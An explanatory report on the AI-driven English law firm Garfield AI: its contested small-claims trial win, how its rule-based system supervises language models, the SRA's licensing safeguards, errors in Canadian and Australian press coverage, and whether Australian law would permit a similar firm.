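# Reactions in Canada and Australia to Garfield AI's English court win

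## The trial, the firm and its English licence

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses software to recover small unpaid debts. Its legal name is Garfield.Law Ltd, and it holds a licence from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses and disciplines solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. It is an early example of an AI-driven firm, a licensed law firm whose client documents are produced mainly by software, with named lawyers answerable for them. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist by training. Young got the idea from helping his brother-in-law, a plumber, collect money from customers who would not pay.

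On 22 June 2026 Garfield AI announced that a client had won a contested trial over about £7,000 in unpaid fees. The firm's software had prepared the papers. The press reported the result as a possible world first, and legal publications in Canada and Australia asked whether the same thing could happen there. No regulator in either country had licensed an equivalent firm.

### The Taquidir claim

The client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, is a freelance human resources consultant who had worked for a hospitality business. *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a feature in the Chinese magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), gives the fullest account of her side and draws on interviews with her, her barrister and both founders. She and the business had only an oral agreement. When the work ended, the business refused to pay her £5,000 for the last two months. According to One Essex Court, her barrister's chambers, the alleged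 agreement went back to a meeting at a bar in Kensington some years earlier, and the two sides disputed its terms and whether it existed.

A lawyer friend told Taquidir that the usual route would not be cheap and pointed her to Garfield. She first logged in during July 2025. The system took her through something like a questionnaire about which invoices she was chasing, what the two sides had agreed, and which parts of the agreement were only spoken and which were supported by emails. Letters to the business produced no payment, and in November 2025 she filed a claim in the county court, which hears most ordinary civil disputes in England and Wales.

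A claim of this size goes to the small claims track, the simplified county court procedure for most money claims up to £10,000. The loser pays little of the winner's legal costs on this track, which is a large part of why Garfield exists. In larger English cases the loser generally pays the winner's lawyers, as Young explained in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. In a small claim, a creditor who hires a solicitor can win and still have to pay most of the bill, so many creditors give up.

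Most small debt claims never need a judge to hear evidence, because the debtor pays, or ignores the claim and loses by default. Here the business hired solicitors, defended the claim and brought a counterclaim, a claim against the claimant in the same proceedings. The Lawyer Portal (2026) puts it at £1,500. In a statement in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, Taquidir said she took the counterclaim as an attempt to intimidate her.

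The counterclaim also gave the software more to do. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists, from Young's account, what the software produced after the first letter. It drafted the particulars of claim, which set out the facts and the sum, and then a response to the defence and counterclaim. It also drafted the directions questionnaire, in which each party tells the court how the case should run, wrote four witness statements, and put together the trial bundle, the paginated file everyone in the courtroom uses.

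Taquidir's evidence ran to about 150 pages of WhatsApp messages, bank records, invoices and forms. The defendant, who had human lawyers, filed five. She told China Newsweek that this made her more nervous because she assumed he was holding something back, though apparently he was not. Given that imbalance, she might have done well with any competent person preparing the file. The software did help her assemble the evidence, and it had advised her to set out the whole story from beginning to end.

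The hearing took place at Wandsworth County Court in London on 14 May 2026 and lasted three hours, with a barrister on each side. Young describes the usual small claims trial as an informal hour in front of a district judge, so this one was longer and more formal than usual. The judge reserved judgment and later awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Law Gazette dates the award to June. Garfield announced it on Monday 22 June, the same day Vioque (2026) reported it in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*. Some later accounts mistake that date for the hearing date.

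Most reports describe all of the £7,000 as unpaid fees, but The Lawyer Portal says the debt was about £5,000 and interest brought it to roughly £7,000. Interest of £2,000 on £5,000 would be high, at 40%, or about 27% a year if the debt was 18 months old, the period China Newsweek mentions in explaining the interest. The total may also include court fees. The judgment would probably settle the point, but nobody appears to have published it.

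The Queensland Law Society's magazine, QLS Proctor, looked for the judgment on two free databases, the National Archives' Find Case Law and BAILII. A footnote in its article *AI law firm's win at trial signals shift for Queensland* records that the judgment was on neither on 23 June 2026. It adds that courts seldom transcribe small claims decisions and that the claim number is not public. The judgment had still not come to light by early December 2026. In late June, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *First court case win for AI powered law firm* that it had seen no public sign that the defendant meant to appeal.

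Almost everything outsiders know about the trial comes from the winning side: the firm, the client, her barrister and his chambers. Their accounts agree on the main facts, and there is no particular reason to doubt that the client won. But outsiders don't have the judge's reasons, so they can't tell which documents the judge relied on or whose evidence she believed.

Even a published judgment would not have bound other courts, because county court decisions do not set binding precedents. The judge was asked whether a business owed a consultant money, not whether an AI-driven firm may lawfully operate. Young told Legal Futures that she must have known about Garfield, because its name was all over the court papers, and that she made no comment, which he takes as a compliment. Her silence is weak evidence of approval, though, because a judge deciding a debt claim has little reason to discuss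 how one side drafted its papers when nobody has objected.

### What the barrister did

The English legal profession has two main branches, solicitors and barristers. A solicitor takes on the client, gathers evidence, writes to the other side and handles the court procedure. A barrister is a specialist advocate whom the solicitor usually brings in later to argue the case before the judge. Most barristers are self-employed and share premises and clerks in groups called chambers.

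Garfield does the work of a solicitor, so it needs a licence, because only regulated people and firms may conduct litigation for others in England. It does not speak in court. Its founders expected many users to present their own cases, which English law allows. On Garfield AI's own podcast, Young described the service as taking the user to the doorstep of the court and said there was a plan to offer junior barristers later.

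Taquidir decided not to speak for herself at the trial, partly because English is not her first language. Young asked the clerks at One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers he knew from his years as a litigator in the City of London, for the names of junior barristers. Taquidir picked Dominic Li from the list, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial. Li had qualified in 2024 and was in his first year as a tenant, or permanent member of chambers. He usually works on cases worth tens of millions of pounds, in which juniors rarely get to speak.

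Li has given the only detailed assessment of the file from a lawyer outside the firm. He received it by email as a PDF of 150 to 200 pages. He told China Newsweek that it was more professional than he had expected and that the witness statements were especially detailed. Such statements normally take several meetings with each witness, after which a lawyer writes up the notes. He was less enthusiastic in Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026), calling the documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". The one mistake he found was in the interest on the debt. He emailed back to have it corrected, which he compared to asking ChatGPT to correct its own error.

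At the hearing, Li cross-examined the other side's witnesses and made the closing submissions. Neither can follow a script, because both depend on what the witnesses have just said. As an example, Li told China Newsweek that the judge asked the defendant whether he really thought the claimant had agreed to do the work for nothing. The defendant said yes. Li said the question would look like a routine check of the defendant's position in a transcript, but in the room he could hear from the judge's tone and pauses that she doubted it. An advocate who notices that doubt can put the argument another way, which Li does not think current AI systems can do.

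Li wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted in The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026), that Garfield's papers gave him "a solid foundation" but that "this was not a case that could be won on paper". Li has an obvious interest in the value of barristers, but his point fits this dispute well. When two people disagree about what they said to each other in a bar, the decision depends heavily on which of them the judge believes, and she forms that view while they give evidence. The result therefore shows that a human advocate could win with the software's papers, but not how Taquidir would have done alone with the same bundle. Many of Garfield's users would be in that position if their claims went to trial.

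### From an invoice to a court document

Garfield uses an expert system to control large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI systems that generate text by predicting likely words, so they can state falsehoods fluently. An expert system follows rules written by people and gives the same output for the same input. Young told the American Arbitration Association that this arrangement was, loosely, like having his years of practice control what the LLMs can and cannot do.

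The user starts a claim by uploading the invoice and any contract, or by importing the data from an accounting program. LLMs extract the facts the claim needs, such as dates, amounts and names. Several run in parallel, each determining how the user's latest input should change one part of the claim. The system then shows the user its interpretation. Long gave the example of a company number on an invoice. The software treats the number as the user's own, fills it in and notifies the user, who can correct it if it is wrong.

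By this stage the facts are in a fixed format that the expert system can test. It uses conventional program code to check whether the sum is within the £10,000 limit and whether the claim is still in time. The time limit is six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for a deed, which is a more formal kind of document. Long insisted that the company does not use an LLM to judge whether a claim looks valid. The system also works out what interest applies and, if the debtor is a company, looks up its accounts at Companies House, the public register, to see whether it could pay.

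The user next chooses between a polite reminder and a letter before action, the formal warning that, under the court's rules, a creditor should send before suing. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the user reviews the facts in the draft before it goes out, and the letter states that Garfield is an AI product. The article also says that if the debtor answers, the system reads the reply, asks the user for any information needed to assess the debtor's reasons, and drafts a response.

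If that fails, the system drafts the claim form and particulars. Once the user has approved and paid for them, it sends them to the county court through a direct data link. From there the path depends on the debtor:

- If the debtor pays, the claim is over.
- If the debtor does not respond, the system helps the user apply for default judgment.
- If the debtor admits the debt, usually while asking for more time, it helps the user deal with that request.
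- If the debtor defends, it prepares the user for a compulsory mediation by telephone and, if the parties do not settle, for trial.

Taquidir's claim took the last of these paths, which few of Garfield's claims do. The rules help least there, because an expert system can encode a deadline or a form but not what somebody said in a bar. QLS Proctor understands that the expert systems produce most documents from fixed templates and precedents, while the LLMs handle conversation and bespoke drafting. If so, the LLMs probably contributed more to the four witness statements, the documents Li praised most, than to anything else in the file.

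The interest error is odd for the opposite reason, because calculating interest is arithmetic on a date, a rate and a sum, which suits the rule-based half of the system. Li did not say what had gone wrong. An LLM may have picked up the wrong start date, to which the rules were then applied correctly, or the rules themselves may have been wrong. The user had approved the documents, and the error went unnoticed until a barrister spotted it.

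The founders chose small debts because they suit this design. The court sets the steps, and the disputes tend to be about facts rather than law. Long calls each stage a "closed problem space", meaning that only a limited number of things can happen next. He also says the team spent more time testing than building. In one of its tests, an LLM plays a user who has a debt, or who turns out not to have one, and the team checks whether the system sorts the case correctly.

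### The SRA's licence

The SRA announced Garfield's authorisation on 6 May 2025 (San Miguel, *Authorising the Algorithm*, 2025). In its news release, the SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services, and said it had examined the firm's processes with the owners before agreeing. It wanted reassurance that the firm would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, as any law firm must. The release also describes several safeguards.

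The system takes no step unless the client has approved it. Taquidir knew what she had agreed, so she was the right person to check a draft for factual errors. Client approval is less effective as a check on law and procedure. A client can confirm the date of an invoice, but she can hardly be expected to know whether the particulars of claim leave out something the court will want. Taquidir also missed the interest error.

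The system also cannot propose case law. The SRA was concerned about hallucinations, false statements generated by an AI system, which in law are most often invented cases or quotations. The ban removes the most dangerous form of that risk. It had little effect on Taquidir, because her dispute was about what two people had agreed. In a claim that depended on a disputed point of law, a person would have to find the relevant case law, and the firm's low prices depend on this seldom happening.

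Supervision covers some of what clients cannot check. The release refers to "supervision and monitoring processes", with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. Young told Law Gazette in 2025 that he was checking every output himself for the time being, but could not keep doing so if the business took off. Legal Futures reported that he planned to move to checking samples chosen by risk.

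Named solicitors, whom the regulator can discipline, are accountable for the firm's standards, for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Young is also the firm's compliance officer for legal practice, who answers to the SRA for whether the firm follows the rules. Like every regulated law firm, Garfield must carry a minimum level of insurance, so that a client who loses money through a bad document can seek compensation. Someone who drafts the same letter with a general chatbot has neither protection.

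Every English law firm has accountable solicitors and compulsory insurance. For Garfield, the SRA added a ban on case law, a rule that the client approves each step and extra scrutiny at the start. It fitted an unusual firm into its existing rules, and the release mentions no special category of licence.

The SRA's stated reason for licensing the firm was access to legal help. Paul Philip, its chief executive, said that with so many people and small businesses struggling to get that help, "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge on innovations". Young added a more defensive motive, telling the American Arbitration Association that regulators, judges and ministers were already worried about people taking ChatGPT's advice into court and wanted a regulated product to exist. He also said that the SRA did not ask for perfection, only for a system that performed at least as well as a reasonably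 competent human. That standard comes from Young's account of the conversation and does not appear in the SRA's release.

Sources disagree about how long approval took. China Newsweek says 18 months, but Young said eight in the American Arbitration Association interview, and Legal Futures and Law Gazette both gave that figure when the news broke in 2025. Eight months is the more reliable figure because Young ran the application, although the SRA's release doesn't give one. The 18 months may include work on the product before the firm applied.

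The SRA said it would monitor the firm closely after approval, and Young has described quarterly meetings at which Garfield reports on what it is learning. Law Gazette and QLS Proctor both describe the safeguards as conditions of the licence, but the SRA's release gives each a sentence or two without calling them conditions. QLS Proctor also points out that the detailed risk-management arrangements behind the approval are not public. A regulator in Brisbane or Toronto that wanted to copy the English licence would have to ask the SRA for those details.

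## What Canadian and Australian publications said, and how it checks out

Canadian and Australian publications covered the story within two days of Garfield's announcement. Two publishers, Momentum Media and Key Media, produced most of the early coverage. Momentum Media owns Lawyers Weekly in Australia. Key Media owns Canadian Lawyer, Australasian Lawyer, NZ Lawyer and the Human Resources Director websites, and several of these carried versions of the same article, so a claim that appears in five articles may have only one source. None of the first reports quoted a Canadian or Australian regulator on the win. The only regulator any of them quoted was Paul Philip of the SRA, whose remark about the drawbridge was a year old.

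### The articles and their arguments

In *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, published in Canadian Lawyer on 22 June, Owens (2026) wrote that AI had begun to compete with lawyers instead of assisting them. Owens relied mainly on the prices, saying that a licensed firm that charges £2 for a letter and £50 to file a claim had "outworked a conventionally staffed legal team in open court". Owens accepted that no Canadian regulator had licensed an equivalent firm and that the verdict would not immediately change this, but thought it had made the question of when Canada might get one more concrete.

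Much of the article concerns Canadian law firms, which have spent two years giving AI the work of junior lawyers. Matthew Peters of McCarthy Tétrault had described a document review that took one hour instead of six. A senior lawyer still has to approve the result, which limits the time saved. Owens did not apply this point to Garfield, which also depends on a senior lawyer's approval. Canadian courts and tribunals have also issued more than 150 rulings on invented citations and arguments since early 2024.

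The Australian version, The Lawyer Mag's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first*, appeared in Australasian Lawyer on 23 June. It opens in nearly the same words, but its local material is different. It reports that no state or territory regulator had moved to approve a firm like Garfield, and that Australian courts were issuing instructions on the use of AI. Large firms were putting their own controls in place. Clayton Utz had obtained a certificate under the international standard for managing AI systems, and MinterEllison had appointed its first chief AI officer. The article leaves Australian regulators to decide when using AI to prepare legal documents becomes the practice of law, and who may do it.

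Lawyers Weekly followed on 24 June with *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026), which relied largely on statements from Garfield's two founders and did not discuss Australian licensing. It did, however, give the correct trial date and quote Li on how much the advocacy had mattered.

Key Media's human resources sites covered the win as a story about unpaid contractors. Sellers (2026) wrote the American version, *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* Human Resources Director's Australian article, under the same headline, reports that about 3.15 million Australians do contract or freelance work and that lawyers charge A$300 to A$700 an hour. At those rates few people would sue over A$13,000, so businesses could leave such invoices unpaid at little risk. The article calls the arrival of a similar tool in Australia "a matter of timing, not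 possibility". Human Resources Director's Canadian article, *An AI lawfirm took an unpaid HR invoice to court and won*, makes the same argument with Ontario rates of C$300 to C$800 an hour and advises human resources departments to warn their finance and legal colleagues.

QLS Proctor was more cautious. It said heavily automated firms were possible in principle but concluded that "Queensland is not ready for robo-lawyers". It said English judges and ministers were more enthusiastic about automation than their Australian counterparts, who still focus on errors, especially in New South Wales. It nevertheless warned solicitors that their work would shrink each year unless they adapted.

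On 7 July the Australian law firm Astris Law took a more optimistic view in *Could an AI Law Firm Launch in Australia?* (2026). It argued that Garfield's real product is its licence, because plenty of companies have built legal chatbots but few have turned one into an approved law firm. Astris thought Australian law was less of an obstacle than most people assume, and said nobody had yet asked an Australian regulator for such an approval. The article ends by inviting companies with similar products to get in touch, so it is partly an advertisement for the firm's help with applying.

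There is little other known Canadian comment on the trial. Insolvency Insider's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* summarizes Owens in one sentence.

Some Australian academic coverage was about a different case with a confusingly similar headline. Monash Lens' *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case* is about Gregory Baker, a computing academic who represented himself at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. He won a ruling that Macquarie University should treat him as an ongoing part-time employee. Baker used several paid AI agents to prepare his case and anticipate the university's arguments. The commission heard him on 12 May, two days before Taquidir's trial.

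Baker had no law firm or barrister, so his win is better evidence than Taquidir's of what a person can do alone with AI. But he was an unusually able user with a narrow dispute, and the tribunal is designed for people without lawyers. His case also isn't relevant to licensing, because he was acting for himself and bought no legal service.

### Whether a lawyer was involved

Owens wrote that Garfield had prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement", and The Lawyer Mag used the same phrase. Robbie wrote that the firm had won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". Legal Cheek published almost the same sentence with "handling" in place of "overseeing", and one may be a paraphrase of the other. The two words differ in meaning here, because a solicitor who checks software's drafts is overseeing the work even if he handles little of it.

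By his own account, Young has overseen Garfield's work from the start. He was checking every output at the launch in May 2025. In August 2025, a month after Taquidir first logged in, the host of the American Arbitration Association podcast introduced him as the solicitor who reviews everything the platform produces, and he did not correct her. In April 2026, a month before the trial, he told the International Bar Association that a lawyer checks any document an LLM has helped create before it goes out (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). China Newsweek reported in August 2026 that Young is the firm's only lawyer and personally reviews every document.

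These accounts run from before Taquidir's first login to after her judgment, so Young very probably looked at her papers. But none is specifically about her file, and all seem to depend on what Young has told people. The April account covers documents that LLMs helped to write, while the August one covers all documents. Under either description, a lawyer would probably have reviewed Taquidir's four witness statements. QLS Proctor acknowledged in June that outsiders did not know how far solicitors or paralegals had taken part behind the scenes.

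It is still unclear how thoroughly Young reviewed Taquidir's witness statement, and nobody has published how long he spent on it. China Newsweek reports that he can get through some documents in a few seconds, depending on their complexity. That might be enough for a polite reminder containing a name, a date and a sum, but it would not be enough for a witness statement about an oral agreement.

The interest error Li found is some evidence that the review has limits. If Young reviewed the document containing the error, he missed it, as Taquidir did. If he checks only what the LLMs write, he may never have seen a wrong figure from the rule-based part of the system.

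One lawyer can probably read everything Garfield produces at its present size. China Newsweek puts the total at about 700 claims in the first 15 months, or roughly 47 a month, and the other side contests only about 1% of them. But visits to the website rose by 1,000% after the win, which may bring more claims than Young can read. Young also told Thomas that a human lawyer seldom needs to change what Garfield produces, and that the person in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Thomas's article gives no figures for how often Young makes changes, and a firm that sells letters for £2 has a strong reason to stop paying a solicitor to read them.

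The correction makes the English example less strange to a Canadian or Australian regulator. Taquidir's papers came from a firm where a solicitor with 25 years' experience says he reads the software's drafts, much as a partner reads a junior's. The trial is therefore weak evidence about firms where no lawyer checks the drafts, although several of the articles described Garfield as one.

### Whether Garfield is the only such firm

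Owens called Garfield the "first and still only" AI-only firm licensed in England and Wales. The New Zealand version of the article, NZ Lawyer's *An AI law firm just won its first court case*, called it the only one anywhere. "First" is right for England, since the SRA used the word, but "still only" was four months out of date because the SRA had licensed LawFairy, an immigration firm, in February 2026. QLS Proctor wrote that "several other examples" had followed Garfield, all doing repetitive work for low fees.

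This mistake made Owens's argument look weaker than it was. A second licence suggests that the SRA was content with the first, or at least not alarmed by it, whereas a single licence could have been an experiment it regretted. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that it had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm. According to the same article, no regulator outside England and Wales had followed the SRA as of April, which fits the Canadian and Australian reports that there was no local equivalent.

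The claim of a "world first" is harder to check. Law Gazette's diary column said some people had questioned it but did not give their reasons. Courts seldom publish small claims decisions, so a similar earlier win could easily have gone unnoticed. Garfield's narrower claim, that this was the first trial won with a *regulated* AI lawyer, is plausible because so few exist. The diary column also tried to interview Garfield through the chat box on its website. The reply used the term "AI legal assistant" rather than "AI lawyer", the firm's marketing term, and said that it could not give legal advice and that anyone wanting advice should instruct a solicitor.

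### The dates

Several Key Media articles date the trial or the award to 22 June, but that was the day of Garfield's announcement, which came after both the 14 May hearing and the judgment. Owens places the win "last month" in one paragraph and refers to "the June 22 trial" in another. NZ Lawyer and both Human Resources Director articles give only the 22 June date.

The wrong date produced a second error. Owens wrote that the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had admitted to AI errors in a court filing "in the same week Garfield won its trial", and that a London court had reprimanded the firm Pinsent Masons some weeks before that. The Australian and New Zealand versions make a similar comparison. The dates don't support this contrast between two famous firms embarrassed by AI and a tiny one that won with it.

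Sullivan & Cromwell's letter of apology to the bankruptcy judge was dated 18 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). That was nearly four weeks before the Garfield trial and more than two months before the announcement. Mullen (2026), the judge in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, issued the Pinsent Masons ruling on 22 May, eight days after Taquidir's hearing. Owens therefore also has the two embarrassments in the wrong order. Canadian Lawyer had already covered both, in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* and *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*.

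The errors were real. Opposing lawyers spotted the ones in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, which cited some authorities that appear not to have existed. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, so it should not make that mistake. The Pinsent Masons case is closer to Garfield's kind of work than the articles indicated. A junior lawyer there had relied on AI-generated references, and the first letter that worried the judge, dated 30 March, misstated an insolvency rule. Barring software from proposing case law does not stop it from misquoting a rule or statute, which a debt claim may well need to cite.

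### Whether the court approved the documents

Human Resources Director told Australian readers that the winning barrister had worked from "AI-drafted documents the court found sufficient". NZ Lawyer went further and called the result "a regulated precedent, confirmed by a court". Neither description is right. The word "sufficient" seems to have come from Li, the claimant's barrister, not the judge.

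The court did accept the papers, in the sense that it heard the case on them, and a defendant with a solicitor and a barrister had every reason to attack a defective claim. The documents therefore probably had no flaw serious enough to defeat the claim. But a court can reach the right result on mediocre papers, especially when the other side files only five pages of evidence.

The articles also made the contest sound more lopsided than it was. Owens described it as a solicitor and a barrister against "a chatbot and a recently called junior advocate". Both sides had a barrister at the hearing, so they differed only in who prepared the papers. Software backed by a solicitor prepared Taquidir's. Human Resources Director described her to Australian readers as a freelancer "working alone", which leaves out the law firm and the barrister she hired.

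### What Taquidir paid

Nearly every article reported that Taquidir spent about £400 and recovered £7,000, but the £400 is only what she paid Garfield. Readers commenting under the Legal Cheek article questioned the figure, since £400 would be a remarkably low fee for a barrister, let alone for a whole case. China Newsweek gives figures for two court fees and says the barrister's fee was less than £1,000. It reports that Taquidir engaged Li herself, so she presumably paid him.

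A winner on the small claims track gets only part of this back. Under rule 27.14 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the judge normally orders the loser to repay the court fees, a small fixed sum for issuing the claim, and limited expenses such as travel to the hearing and lost earnings. The winner can recover further legal costs only if the loser has behaved unreasonably. Applied to Taquidir's claim, the usual rule gives roughly this:

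| Item | Amount | Normally recoverable by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield's charges | about £400 | little or none |
| Court fee to start the claim | £455 | yes |
| Court fee for the hearing | £345 | yes |
| Barrister | under £1,000 | no |
| Total | under £2,200 | about £800 |

If she received the £800 in court fees on top of the £7,000, the case cost her less than £1,400 and she kept more than £5,600. If the reported £7,000 already includes the fees, she kept more than £4,800. The second reading would also make the interest on the £5,000 she was owed easier to believe, reducing it from about £2,000 to £1,200. Over 18 months, that is 16% a year instead of 27%, which is still high.

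All this assumes that the business has paid. A judgment is an order to pay, and if the debtor ignores it, the creditor has to spend more time and money enforcing it. Many of the articles describe the £7,000 as recovered, but none reports whether or when the money arrived.

The £50 that several articles quote for filing a claim needs the same correction. It is Garfield's charge for preparing the claim, and the court's own fee in this case was nine times as much. Human Resources Director told Canadian readers that filing a claim form costs about C$94, but an English creditor would pay £505 in total to start a claim of this size, or nearly C$950 at the article's exchange rate. The American version's headline summary credits the £2 letter to Taquidir, but it may not have been part of her case. China Newsweek reported that her cheapest document cost £7 and that none cost more than £100.

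Li's fee was unusually low too. He normally charges £200 an hour, and he spent two days preparing and three hours in court. Assuming eight-hour days, that would come to £3,800 at his normal rate. Taquidir would then have spent about £5,000 in total, as much as the business had refused to pay her. Li takes small cases like this as a sideline because they give him a chance to speak in court. An ordinary Garfield user can't count on finding a barrister from a leading commercial set on those terms, and presenting the case alone would be cheaper but riskier.

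Garfield did save her money. China Newsweek says lawyers' fees in such a case are usually £1,500 to £3,000. If that covers the solicitor's work alone, she saved between £1,100 and £2,600, almost none of which she could have recovered by winning. She also paid in stages and owed Garfield nothing while it was first recording her account. She told the magazine she had not wanted to spend a large sum before knowing whether she would get anything back.

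The saving matters more to someone who loses. If the judge had believed the defendant, Taquidir would have lost up to £2,200 and might also have had to pay the £1,500 counterclaim. A freelancer considering a case like hers was therefore risking about £3,700, plus the other side's limited expenses, to win £7,000. Many people with a good claim would take that chance, but it is a different decision from risking £400.

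### Which arguments survive

Owens was right that Garfield does work a solicitor would otherwise do, at a price most solicitors could not match. Counting Young's review, the competitor is a law firm that needs very little of a lawyer's time for each claim. It is less clear that Garfield takes business from anyone. Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers and that her case would not have existed without Garfield. If so, the software created work for Li and for the lawyers on the other side. Young also told the American Arbitration Association that a sizeable share of his early users were law firms collecting debts owed to them or their clients. Garfield is both a tool that lawyers use and a service that competes with them, so Owens's distinction between the two doesn't fit it well.

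The human resources articles were right about the direction of costs. A business that refuses to pay a freelancer now has more reason to expect a claim, at least in England, even though the amount at stake is several times what the articles reported. Their confident prediction that a similar service will reach Australia has much less support. An English price does not show what an Australian regulator would allow, and no regulator was consulted for the articles.

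The corrections barely affect Astris Law's argument, which rests mainly on Australian licensing law and very little on the trial. Its commercial forecast looks doubtful, though. Astris expects the first approved firm to have a head start "measured in years", but the SRA licensed LawFairy about nine months after Garfield. The two firms work in different fields, so this is only a partial test. Astris also gives no source for its claim that nobody has applied in Australia. The claim may well be true, but an application could be under way without being public.

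QLS Proctor's account is the most accurate. It dated the trial to May, said that other firms had followed Garfield and that the amount of human supervision was unknown, and qualified the £400 cost with "reportedly".

Nearly all the coverage read too much into a single trial win. Of about 700 Garfield claims, only Taquidir's has reached a hearing. The firm's routine work would be better evidence, but the published figures are limited. Garfield says users have started more than 600 claims and that it has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, or about £830 for each claim started. Owens shortened this to £500,000 recovered, but a resolved claim might be one that the debtor paid in full, the parties settled for half, or the creditor dropped. A law society or court considering a similar service would need to know how many of the 700 fell into each group.

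## Whether Australian law would allow a similar firm

A firm that worked exactly as Garfield does now could probably open in Sydney, Melbourne or Perth without a special licence. The company would notify the state regulator that it intended to practise law. One of its directors would have to be a solicitor with a practising certificate, the annual licence that individual Australian lawyers need to practise. The law is much less clear about how closely that solicitor would have to check the software's work. Regulators in those states expect lawyers to verify AI-drafted documents personally. Young says he reads everything Garfield produces, which would probably satisfy them, but his plan to check only samples might not.

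### Which regulator

No national body licenses Australian law firms. The Law Council of Australia coordinates the profession across the country, but as The Lawyer Mag pointed out, it does not authorise firms. That job belongs to the states and territories. New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia share a statute, the Legal Profession Uniform Law. They also share a set of Uniform Rules, which the Legal Services Council makes, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *What are legal profession rules?*

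Each of the three states still has its own regulator. A company in New South Wales deals with the Law Society of NSW, which is also the solicitors' professional association, and one in Western Australia deals with the Legal Practice Board. Victoria has a board and a commissioner. The Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *Submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission* (2025) describes them as independent statutory authorities that operate as one body in practice.

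Queensland, South Australia, Tasmania and the two mainland territories have their own Acts, such as Queensland's Legal Profession Act 2007. The differences between them matter less because solicitors in most of the country follow versions of the Australian Solicitors' Conduct Rules.

Section 44 of the Uniform Law limits founders' choice of regulator, though Astris Law advises them to think about which to approach and in what order. A lawyer can apply for a practising certificate in a state only if she reasonably intends to practise mainly there, but once she has it, she can act for clients in the other states too. A Melbourne solicitor can't apply in Perth just because the regulator there seems friendlier, but she can serve Perth clients from Melbourne.

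### When software is practising law

Section 10 of the Government of Western Australia's *Legal Profession Uniform Law (WA)* bans any entity, including a company, from engaging in legal practice unless it is a "qualified entity". AustLII's copy of the *Legal Profession Uniform Law (NSW)* has the same wording. The maximum penalty is a fine of 250 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. An unqualified entity must also repay whatever its customers paid, which would hurt a business that relies on thousands of very small fees.

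The statute defines engaging in legal practice to include practising law or providing legal services, and it defines legal services as work done in the ordinary course of legal practice. These definitions are circular, so the courts have had to work out what they cover.

The Law Society of NSW's *Prohibition on engaging in legal practice by unqualified entities* (2018) treats *Cornall v Nagle*, a 1995 Victorian decision, as a leading case. The judge described three ways an unqualified person can illegally practise law. She may do a solicitor's usual work in a way that leads people to think she is one. She may do something that a statute or court rule reserves for lawyers. Or she may do work that the public needs trained people to do, such as giving legal advice for reward as part of a course of conduct.

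The Queensland case *Legal Services Commissioner v Walter* is closer to Garfield's work. The state's Supreme Court restrained an unqualified person who had advised people to start proceedings and drafted their pleadings and submissions. Garfield's software drafts the same kinds of documents and guides users from one step to the next. A company that sold such software in Australia without a licence would be taking a serious risk.

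It is harder to say whether a general chatbot breaks the law. QLS Proctor's *ChatGPT creator sued over chatbot's use as substitute lawyer* (2026) considers how Queensland law would apply to the conduct alleged in *Nippon Life*, a lawsuit against OpenAI. It finds that conduct "not entirely dissimilar" to Walter's. Queensland's ban covers free as well as paid help, and a "person" in Queensland legislation generally includes a corporation, so OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its help was free or that it is a company. But it is unsettled whether a ban written with human practitioners in mind applies to an automated system. Bell and Rogers discuss the wider problem of protecting consumers when non-lawyers use technology to sell legal services directly to the public in *Regulating legal services by non-lawyers*.

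Astris puts the same uncertainty first among the questions that would decide an Australian application. It matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell similar drafting without a solicitor, but hardly at all to a firm like Garfield, because a company can become a law practice, which is a qualified entity under section 6 of the Uniform Law.

The law also restricts how such a company could advertise. Under section 12, anyone who uses the title "lawyer" is presumed to be claiming a right to practise, and section 11 bans unqualified entities from making that claim. Garfield markets its product as an "AI lawyer". A licensed firm could probably do the same in Australia if it didn't mislead anyone, but an unlicensed one would risk prosecution.

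### Setting up the company

Section 32 allows lawyers to provide legal services through any business structure, subject to the rest of the law. A technology company would normally choose an incorporated legal practice, which is a law firm run as a company. Non-lawyers may own such a firm, but a qualified lawyer must supervise it. Daniel Long, Garfield's physicist co-founder, could own part of an Australian version and share in its income.

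The company's two main obligations are to notify the regulator that it intends to practise (section 104) and to have at least one "authorised principal" (section 105). The Law Society of NSW's *Incorporated Legal Practice Toolkit* (2021) gives the notice period in that state as at least 14 days and explains that the company does not itself hold a practising certificate. An authorised principal is a director whose own certificate allows her to practise as a principal and to supervise others. A newly qualified solicitor can't fill the role, because section 49 normally requires her to work under supervision for 18 months or two years first.

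These provisions give the regulator no power to reject the notice on the ground that software will write the firm's documents. The SRA took about eight months to approve Garfield. In New South Wales, the same company could give notice and start work two weeks later if it already had its solicitor and insurance.

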